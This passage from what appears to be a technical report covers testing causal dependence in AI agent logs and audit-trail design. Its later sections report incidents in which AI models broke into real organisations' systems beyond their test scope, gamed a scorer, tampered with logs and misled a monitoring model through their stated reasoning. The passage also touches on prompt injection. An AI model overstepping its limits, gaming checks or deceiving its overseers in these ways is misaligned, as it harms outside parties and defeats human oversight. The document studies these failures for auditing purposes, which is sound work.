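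$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\, s.$$

Here $h_L$ is the activation for the low-authority prompt, $s$ is the direction that represents authority, and $z_H$ and $z_L$ measure how far the high- and low-authority activations extend along $s$. If, after the swap, the model accepts the low-authority source about as often as the high-authority one, $s$ mediates the effect. Swaps along random directions serve as a control.

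Such tests could show whether Copilot recognised the hidden commands in the EchoLeak case as untrusted, which the log does not show. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question in agents under prompt injection. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect whether the model represented a text as an instruction or as data. But a probe's success does not identify a change to the activations that would alter the next action. Yu and colleagues did reduce the attacks' success by editing activations at the planted text or just before the action, using the difference between hijacked runs and runs that resisted the attack. The same edits had little effect at random positions, and edits learned from one way of delivering the attack worked poorly on others.

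Okcu and colleagues found a wider gap between predicting a model's behaviour from its activations and controlling it by changing them. They could predict fairly well how decided the model was from the activations at the end of the reasoning, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. They note that the information might still play a part that their edits failed to reach. If several components carry the same information, patching one of them may change nothing, as with the two files in DUPLICATE.

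For now, activation patching is best used as supporting evidence. If restoring a few activations brings the harmful action back, that helps explain how the input took effect, but a negative result means little. The test requires the model's weights, which for most commercial agents only the developer has, and the developer may have an interest in the outcome. Researchers also usually average over many prompts to find a reliable effect, whereas an auditor has to explain a single run.

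### The other four cases

- COPY. If the agent has also written the account number in its reasoning, and either the file or the reasoning would be enough for the payment, the natural direct and indirect effects each equal the total effect. Together they come to twice the total, so an auditor who measured only one of them would credit the whole payment to one route.
- SWITCH. The page raises the probability of an instant wire from 0.3 to 0.9. If the agent chooses the wire 80% of the time when it has the reasoning from the original run but not the page, the natural indirect effect through the reasoning is 0.5 of the total 0.6.
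- DUPLICATE. One file alone has no total effect to divide, so the auditor has to treat the two files as a single input. Activation patching might reveal which file the model drew the number from.
- REFUSAL. The amount on the invoice affects the card charge by two routes. The agent copies it into the charge, and because it is above the limit it also triggers the refusal that sends the agent to the card. If the auditor lowers the amount below the limit but keeps the recorded refusal, the agent would probably still charge the card, for the smaller sum. If the auditor also lets the permission check run again, the first payment goes through and the agent has no reason to use the card.

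## What a log must hold for dependence to be tested later

After an incident, an auditor can read the transcript in an ordinary log and judge which step or input was responsible. The auditor can get stronger evidence by restoring the run, changing one thing and letting the agent continue, but only if someone saved the necessary material while the agent was working.

### Finding the cause by reading

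Researchers use benchmarks of failed runs to measure how well people or models can find causes by reading logs. In each run, a label marks the step with the decisive error. In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures by teams of agents, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. This definition is counterfactual, but the models tested had to apply it by reading the logs. The best model found the labelled step about 14% of the time, and Shah cites this figure against judging from logs.

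Results have since improved. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight reading strategies on 1,228 failed runs, using the same model throughout. Some of the runs came from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a larger benchmark with 12,326 failures. *Who&When Pro* replayed the first part of a successful run exactly and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), another method for finding faulty steps, it kept only the errors that changed the outcome from success to failure, so each label was tested by experiment.

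| Failed runs | Errors | Correct step, reading the whole transcript at once | Correct step, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-designed team | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 54.3% | 65.4% |

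The first and third rows both cover a team design called Magentic-One, but accuracy is far higher in the third, where the errors were injected. Differences in the tasks and run lengths may contribute, but injected errors are probably also easier to spot, so the first two rows are a better guide for an auditor investigating a real incident. Longer runs are also harder. On the injected Magentic-One failures, BLADE found the right step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% of longer ones.

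BLADE prompts the model to identify which earlier events each event depended on, then checks whether the agent used the most likely sources faithfully. In one run, a program correctly reported that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. A link between the two steps is correct but does not show the misreading. On four of the sets, adding the inferred links alone changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points, and checking how the agent used each source added another 2.4 to 3.4 points. This fits Zhao's finding that links reconstructed from logs predicted failures no better than scrambled ones.

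Even a high score for identifying the step that caused a failure may mean little. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Most failures in their customer-service runs were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early, and by convention these were labelled at the point where it stopped. They found by replay that only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that put the goal out of reach, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule did little better than chance. Several published methods beat the rule on other data, but many failures have no single decisive step.

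Tools can help the reader of a log. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model investigated failures on a software-engineering benchmark and could run code and tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Its best version reached an agreement score of 0.833, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 among human annotators. How much the sandbox helped depended on the model, and weaker models too often attributed the agent's own failures to defects in the task.

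### The case for an executed test

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims that an agent acted because of something in its history should back the claim with an experiment. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in what the claim names. They say an experiment is needed because a reader can see from a transcript that two things occurred together, but not that one caused the other. They cite an analysis of 150 runs in which agents often failed to verify results even when the run succeeded, so a skipped check in a failed run is not enough to establish why it failed.

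They had the same problem when they used a public collection of attacks on agents to test whether harmful content was more effective in a response from an outside service or in local material such as files and memory. Service responses accounted for 84.9% of the unsafe runs, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of all tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe run were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not establish a difference in either direction.

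Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort the possible edits to an agent's history into four kinds:

1. Healed history. The auditor corrects an error where it stands, such as the outdated account number in COPY.
2. Provenance swap. The words stay the same but appear to come from a different source. In COPY, the account number could come from the user instead of a file. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that they cite, models pointed out a wrong claim much more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own thought, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points.
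3. Placebo history. The auditor substitutes uninformative text of the same length. In SWITCH, this would be an equally long web page with nothing about timing, which separates the effect of the warning from the effect of a longer context.
4. Counterfactual injection. The auditor adds an error, an outdated value or a summary to a run that had none. For RELAY, this could mean planting the false note in a run where the first agent had saved the right number.

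They would also accept a method that takes fewer resources, such as a trained reader, if someone had validated it on a representative set of executed tests. *AgenTracer* partly meets this standard. It trained a small model on failures labelled through replay and deliberate faults, and on Who&When this model outperformed much larger ones by up to 18%. But training on experimental data does not by itself establish how reliable the model's verdicts are on a new kind of incident.

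### Snapshots that agree with each other but not with the run

An executed test is reliable only if the restored state matches the original. Restoring a snapshot several times and comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from data, which change if the data changes) can show that the copies match one another, but they may all lack the same information. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's replay experiment, the restored copies had identical hashes, and five continuations from each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 test states. Yet the continuations differed from the original run in 9 or 20 of those states, depending on how often tools failed, because the snapshots lacked the position of the random number generator.

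The environment used this random number generator to decide whether a tool call failed. Every restored copy restarted the random sequence from the beginning, so all five had the same failures, which differed from those in the original run. The hashes could not reveal this because a hash covers only what is in the snapshot. Comparing a restored copy with the original run revealed the difference, and comparing it with a copy rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the start would have too.

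The final graded result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would also have missed the problem. A fixed program chose the actions, so it is unclear how much such differences would change a language model's behaviour. In a second environment, the software ignored the restored database files and kept using a copy in memory. It raised no error, and only a comparison of the database contents revealed the failure.

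Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who reports an executed test to measure how closely an unedited restored run matches the original and publish the figure. None of the methods they found does this, not even Causal Agent Replay, which they consider closest to their standard. How close the match must be depends on the claim. A claim about what would have happened on one occasion with the same random numbers requires an exact match, but an estimate of how much an input raises an action's probability requires only that restored runs take each action about as often as the original system did.

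### Hosted models, live tools and a changed world

An exact match is often impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent byte-identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable calls reproduced the original output. All 34 calls reproduced it on a server they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed. Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably fix the problem, for the reasons Shah gives.

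An auditor can still estimate probabilities from repeated runs, but the original run is a single sample. Suppose the agent in SWITCH now chooses the instant wire in 60% of re-runs with the web page present. The auditor cannot tell from the one recorded wire whether the probability was also 60% at the time, or was 90% and the provider has since changed the model. A company could reduce this uncertainty by sampling the decision 20 more times whenever the agent proposes a large payment, without executing the extra calls. If 18 of the 20 samples were wires, the 95% confidence interval for the probability would be 0.68 to 0.99, which is wide but would let the auditor detect a large change.

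When a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the provider can repeat the test. Testing another model would only show what that model depends on. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy; otherwise, it has to run the tests while the model is still available. Searching for copied content is possible with or without the model.

Re-running a payment would pay the supplier again, so the auditor can instead feed the recorded tool results back to the agent for as long as it makes the recorded calls. If an edited history leads the agent to make a new call, the log won't contain its result, and the auditor will need a sandbox or a simulated tool. The verdict then depends partly on how realistic the simulated result is. The outside world may also have changed since the original run. If the log in SWITCH contains only the web page's address, and the supplier has since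 removed the warning, the auditor no longer has the input whose influence is being tested.

Teacher-forced replay avoids these difficulties with tools because it resamples only the final action. It needs the exact context, the same model and the same settings, but no tool has to run. Restarting the agent from an earlier point requires everything else as well.

### What to save for each kind of dependence

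| Kind of dependence | What to save during the run | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value reuse | Full text of inputs and arguments; the reported source of each argument; the source of each memory note | In RELAY, the trail ends at the note |
| Control-flow dependence | Refused and failed calls with the reasons, retries and approvals; any plan, its conditions and their results; the descriptions of the available tools | In REFUSAL, the card charge seems to follow from the invoice alone |
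| Counterfactual dependence | The exact context at each step, the model version and the sampling settings; for restarts, also random states and a snapshot of files and databases | In SWITCH, nobody can test whether the agent would have sent a wire anyway |
| Causal mediation | Each version of every note, summary, message and piece of reasoning, with its writer, its readers and the times | In RELAY, nobody can separate the note's effect from that of a message between the agents |

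Tests for joint causes need the same material as tests for counterfactual dependence, only with more runs.

The exact context matters most, because nearly every test uses it. It includes system messages, tool descriptions and documents, all in their original order. A company that uses a hosted service may not have all of this. In Codex, for example, the server adds a system message, and part of a shortened history is encrypted. The company would then need the provider to keep the missing parts or run the tests.

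A log should also show where records are missing. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, changes the text and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the policy. Even if the log shows no refusal, one may have occurred. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need markers for the start and end of each phase to distinguish a phase that never happened from one that was not recorded.

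### What current formats hold

The draft OpenTelemetry conventions make recording chat history optional. If a company leaves it out, auditors cannot search the log for copied content or use it for a re-run.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an agreed internet standard. Each record must contain twelve fields, including the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a link to the previous record. The record contains a hash of a tool call's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. An auditor who suspects that a call used a particular account number, and knows the rest of the call, can hash the call with that number and check for a match. Without a specific value to test, the auditor can't search the log for the arguments. Testing for dependence therefore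 relies on the raw text, which the format allows but does not require companies to keep in a separate system linked to the records.

The draft handles refusals well. A blocked action has the outcome "denied", and the record can include a reason code, which would identify the spending limit in REFUSAL. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the software must write one record before any action that moves money and another afterwards. But the model's name is optional, and there is no dedicated field for the random state or for the source of an argument. Each record's "parent" is the record before it, so the link shows only the order of records and not influence.

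*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log format that covers a model's whole life, from its training data through evaluation and approval to deployment, and records who authorised each change. If a bank's assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage months ago, the trail would show which model version, prompt template and sampling settings were in use that day. An auditor needs these facts to set up a valid re-run, and they are often scattered across configuration files and emails. For individual requests, though, the sample software stores mainly hashes, response times and an optional short preview. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that such trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation".

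Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It records each call's full arguments, the output, the time and the decision to allow, block or refer the call to a person. The median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so recording calls in detail is practical. An auditor could search these records for reused values and analyze refusals. But Aegis doesn't capture the context that led to each call, so a re-run would need a separate log of that context.

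*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, parameters, rejected plans and "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Software can record the first three, but influence depends on what the agent would have done if the retrieved information had been different or absent. A log can therefore hold at most the agent's own account of that influence and the material needed to test for it later.

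### Keeping the record intact

Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system lets entries be added but not changed or removed. At the third, each record contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it. Wang and colleagues found few systems that reported this kind of protection.

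A chain of hashes does not stop someone who controls the whole log from altering an entry and recomputing every later hash, so Sharif recommends storing a final hash for each session in a separate system. The chain also cannot show that the records were true or complete when the software wrote them. An agent that writes its own log could leave something out, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did try to tamper with logs. For agents with stronger identity verification, Sharif therefore recommends that a separate component write the records.

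Some evidence can survive without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When all the agents' names were removed, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method could help an auditor trace which agent passed on a false account number, but not what made that agent write it.

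### Storage and privacy

Saving the exact context need not take much space. Suppose a run has 200 steps and its context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, at about four bytes each. Storing the whole context at every step would take about 40 megabytes. If each step only adds to the previous context, as in Codex, the log can store just the additions, which total 400 kilobytes. When the harness shortens the history, it has to save the new context in full. Validators must reject any of Sharif's records larger than 256 kilobytes, so even the compact version needs separate storage.

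The state of a random number generator usually takes up a few kilobytes at most. Snapshots of files and databases can be much larger, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that restoring a sandbox from a checkpoint now takes few resources. A company could also take snapshots only before payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

Privacy is the more serious problem, because the context needed for a re-run may hold customers' emails, bank details and employees' messages. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping descriptive data instead of raw text where possible, and they warn that a log should not become a pretext for monitoring workers or users. Hashes reduce the exposure but do not remove it. If the rest of a hashed call is known, a computer can recover a ten-digit account number by trying all ten billion possibilities.

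Redaction protects people better but weakens the test. Replacing a name or an account number with a placeholder changes the context, so the re-run measures the model's response to something it never received in the original run. Deleting an input has wider effects, because everything the agent read early in a run stays in its context later. If a customer has an email erased, the auditor loses the exact context of every step after the agent read it. Sharif's format can preserve a hash that proves the email existed, but the auditor can't use the hash to re-run the agent.

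A workable compromise is to keep two stores. The first holds hashes, times, refusals and approvals, and auditors can read it for as long as claims may arise. The second holds the encrypted raw text of runs with consequential actions. The company keeps this text for a shorter period, which it must choose, and logs every access to it. An auditor who receives a complaint after that period ends will have only the first store to examine.

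## Incident investigation: a case where stated reasons and tested causes differed

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It based its explanation of the break-ins on what the models had written in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation six weeks later, after re-running the models from edited transcripts.

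### The explanation in July

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which followed a review of 141,006 test runs, describes what the models did:

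- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its intended target, found a real company with the same name, and took data from it. This happened in four runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. Fifteen real systems did so. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
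- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched elsewhere and broke into another company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic wrote that the models had acted on a false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. It also cautiously noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

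According to this explanation, the prompt and the surroundings led the model to believe that its targets were simulated, and that belief led it to attack. If the belief did lead to the attacks, a model with more reason to doubt that its targets are simulated should attack less often. The transcripts could not confirm this, because they contained only the model's own account of what it believed, which Wang and colleagues call a declared relation.

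In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning in the models, which interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and to their recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

### Mythos 5: evidence changed its statements but not its actions

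The Mythos 5 run contains almost 1,900 actions. At action 67, the model was about to commit to publishing the package. Anthropic edited the preceding tool output to include stronger signs of either a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or a simulation. It then sampled the next five turns many times.

In about 11% of re-runs with the original output, the model wrote that its target might be real. With the evidence of a real system, it wrote this in 88% of re-runs. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of re-runs in every version. Anthropic repeated the test at action 58, when the model was still exploring and had done no harm. From that point, the model acted outside the exercise in between 74% and 89% of re-runs, and the evidence again had no significant effect on the rate.

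The model's statements about its target therefore depended counterfactually on the evidence, with a difference of 0.77 between the two probabilities, while its actions showed no such dependence. The July explanation treats the model's reasoning as a mediator between evidence and action, but here the edit greatly changed the reasoning without changing how often the model continued the attack.

We can infer from equal averages what would have happened in the recorded run only if we assume monotonicity, which here means that evidence of a real system never makes the model more willing to attack. This assumption seems plausible, and if it holds, this evidence would not have changed the outcome of that run.

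A more explicit edit did change the outcome. Anthropic added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In re-runs with this line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Whether the line stopped the attack therefore depends on whether that search counts as the same action as the original upload.

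The July explanation was therefore partly right. Mythos 5 did avoid a target when the evidence left it no way to describe that target as simulated. But its attack did not depend on having good reason to think the target was simulated, since it attacked at the same rate when it had written that the target might well be real. The results fit a model that continues until it has no excuse left. Adding more realistic detail to the environment would therefore probably have achieved little as a remedy.

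Anthropic also inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table gives the share of re-runs in which the model stopped immediately.

| Position of the reminder | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Last item in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started it. The reminder was still in the context after three turns, so an auditor who only checked whether the model had received the rule would miss the loss of influence. But the figures do not separate the effect of the reminder's age from the effect of the turns that followed it. If those turns came from the original transcript, the model wrote them without any reminder, and the edited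 context shows it apparently ignoring the rule three times. In a live run, the model could have stopped right after receiving the reminder. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of how often a real reminder would work.

### How the stated belief arose

Anthropic next examined why Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. It showed each tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the context, and asked whether the output came from a real system. The fresh copies attributed 79% of the outputs to real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real at 1% of actions, described it as part of the simulation at 72%, and did not address the question at 27%.

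The model could evidently recognise the evidence, so its interpretation depended on the rest of its context. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question, while the original model was working on something else.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250. It fell almost to zero after the harness first replaced the long history with a summary, then rose to about 40% after the second replacement. An investigator who asked at only one point could have reported almost any level of awareness, depending on the point chosen.

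The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When the question came as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

Tools for reading the model's activations gave weaker evidence. The model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these, a program that translates activations into sentences produced text indicating that the environment was real. Such programs can produce unfounded text, and Anthropic treats this result as suggestive at most.

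Mythos 5's stated belief also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included its written reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nobody was at risk. Investigators who use a language model to read their logs could compare its verdicts with and without the agent's explanations, which takes far less work than re-running the agent.

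### The research model: a stop that rarely happened again

In the July report, the research model was the encouraging case because it recognised a real company's name and ended its attack. Anthropic re-ran the model from that point and counted how often it stopped the attack within ten actions, then repeated the test with an edited context and with fixed opening words for the model's reasoning.

| Version | Re-runs in which the model backed off |
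|---|---|
| Original context | 5.5% |
| Company name or other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The general and singular questions have different answers in the first two rows. In general, recognising a real company seldom made the model stop, since it raised the stopping rate by only 5.5 percentage points. In the run where the model did stop, the name was probably decisive, because the model never stopped in re-runs without it. The probability of necessity is 1 if both rates are exact, but a limited number of re-runs makes this less certain. If Anthropic had observed no stops in 100 re-runs, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%, and the lower bound would fall to roughly 0.45.

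The stopping rate in the unedited version may be low because the original stop was lucky, as Anthropic suggests, or because the re-runs differed from the original in some way that made stopping less likely. One recorded stop is not enough to tell which. Anthropic is also unsure whether successive decisions to continue are independent. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If the decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely.

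In the last three rows, the mediator was set by hand. The final row is best compared with the neutral opening, because inserting text alone raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%. The content of the statement therefore accounts for a rise of 86 percentage points. In this model, unlike Mythos 5, the weak link seems to be between the evidence and the reasoning. The model always stopped once its reasoning asserted that the situation was real, but without the inserted statement it seldom reached that conclusion firmly enough to stop.

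Other tests support this reading. Earlier in the run, the model had used about 50,000 tokens to investigate whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, so the mistake was typical. A fresh copy attributed 66% of the individual pieces of evidence to the real internet, compared with 31% in the model's original reasoning. When Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets and always began looking for simulated ones instead.

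One cause was the design of the test. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it validly explained how a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When re-run from the point where it lost its target, the model always gave up within four turns. When re-run from the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The attack therefore depended partly on the lack of a penalty-free way to end the task, which would not be found by searching what the model had read.

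Anthropic found a fourth incident in August that suggests the same conclusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error prevented the command to do so from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into an outsider's system. It seems likely that a working command would have prevented the break-in, but nobody has shown this because Anthropic has not tested this run in the same depth.

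### Opus 4.7: an edit that told the model nothing new

Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that it had reached a real company, and when Anthropic asked, it confirmed this 89% of the time. It also claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its answers. Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately by editing the transcript:

| Edit | Any contact with the real system | Attempts to change data, bypass logins or scan |
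|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made no difference, but this is weak evidence that the model's action didn't depend on the company being real. The model already had that information, so the edit added nothing new. An auditor testing whether an action depends on a belief has to check that the edit changed the belief. In the Mythos 5 test, the evidence did change what the model stated, so the lack of effect on its actions is more informative.

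The two notices show that the attack depended on the absence of a clear prohibition. The notice on the system reduced contact of any kind by two thirds and the more aggressive actions by about nine tenths. Most of the remaining contact was reading pages or data.

### From the context to the training

All the edits so far keep the model and change what it receives. Anthropic also kept the context and changed the model. At Mythos 5's action 67, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step in every re-run, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. The context alone therefore does not explain the attack. (Mythos 5 took the next step in 77% of these re-runs, a higher figure than the 45% above. The tests covered different numbers of turns and apparently counted different actions, so the two are not comparable.)

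Replaying one model's history with another makes the second model continue a plan it did not make, so Anthropic also built new simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Opus 5 in 31%. In these exercises, the models were correct when they said their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

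To look for a cause in training, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained it with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which had trained without those exercises, scored about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, but it did not find a single root cause. The experiment shows that training affected the general tendency toward biased reasoning, but it does not establish that different training would have prevented the PyPI attack.

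### How far to trust the tests

Anthropic lists several weaknesses. In multi-turn re-runs, another Claude model invented the tool results, which may have differed from what the real systems would have returned. Language models also graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. A consistent grading error distorts a comparison between two versions of a transcript less than it distorts a single percentage, so the contrast between 11% and 88% is more reliable than either figure.

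Anthropic also re-ran only the later part of each transcript, so everything the model had already done remained in the context and may have encouraged it to continue. The re-runs can show what a decision depended on, given that history, but not how likely a new run would be to reach the same point. Anthropic does not report a separate check of how closely its simulated tools reproduced the original runs, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask of anyone who reports a replay.

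Anthropic still places most trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting these. It is more cautious about resampling, which is sensitive to details of the set-up. That caution is reasonable for the exact rates. But the July explanation was based on the written reasoning, and only a method that does not depend on the model's own account revealed the problem.

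Anthropic was also studying its own products. It chose which points to test, wrote the edits and designed the graders, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Its September findings are more credible because they were more damaging to the company than its July ones. Outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of the log against the redacted transcript it published of the Mythos 5 run, but to repeat the experiments they would need the model as it ran in the test, without its usual safeguards.

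METR signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to further transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The initial period was eight weeks from about early September, and the parties can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October it published a narrower review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and so does not provide the missing check on the experiments.

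### A similar result from outside the company

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs had unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

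Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested what the attack depended on by editing the summary that replaces an agent's history when it becomes too long:

1. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
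3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate re-runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 re-runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. This result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 re-runs.

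UK AISI did not build the model, and its result agrees with Anthropic's main finding. The results differ in one respect, which is that a single unambiguous line stopped the original attack in Anthropic's test, while 16 additions did not in UK AISI's. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output and UK AISI's additions were in a summary of past work, so the fading effect of the scope reminder may explain the difference. However, the tasks and targets also differed, and neither group tested this explanation.

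Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect. Their study shares some limits with Anthropic's, including simulated tools and grading by a Claude model.

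### Inferring motive without re-running the agents

Those investigating the attack on Hugging Face had to explain the behaviour of far more agents, and they had less access for running experiments. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Each agent had a security task, and many of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way.

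The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They based this on the agents' written reasoning. For the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, they had other AI agents read the transcripts and label each agent's motives:

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
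| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several motives. When the AI readers had to choose a main one, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The readers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents under investigation. They often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, as did Anthropic's monitor.

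The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, about 1.2 million message board entries, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. This was excellent access for text analysis. But they could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators therefore could not edit an agent's context to test whether it would still have joined. OpenAI also set the dates and questions in scope, and could redact information that was not public. Some of the transcripts were unreliable because agents had altered parts of the record.

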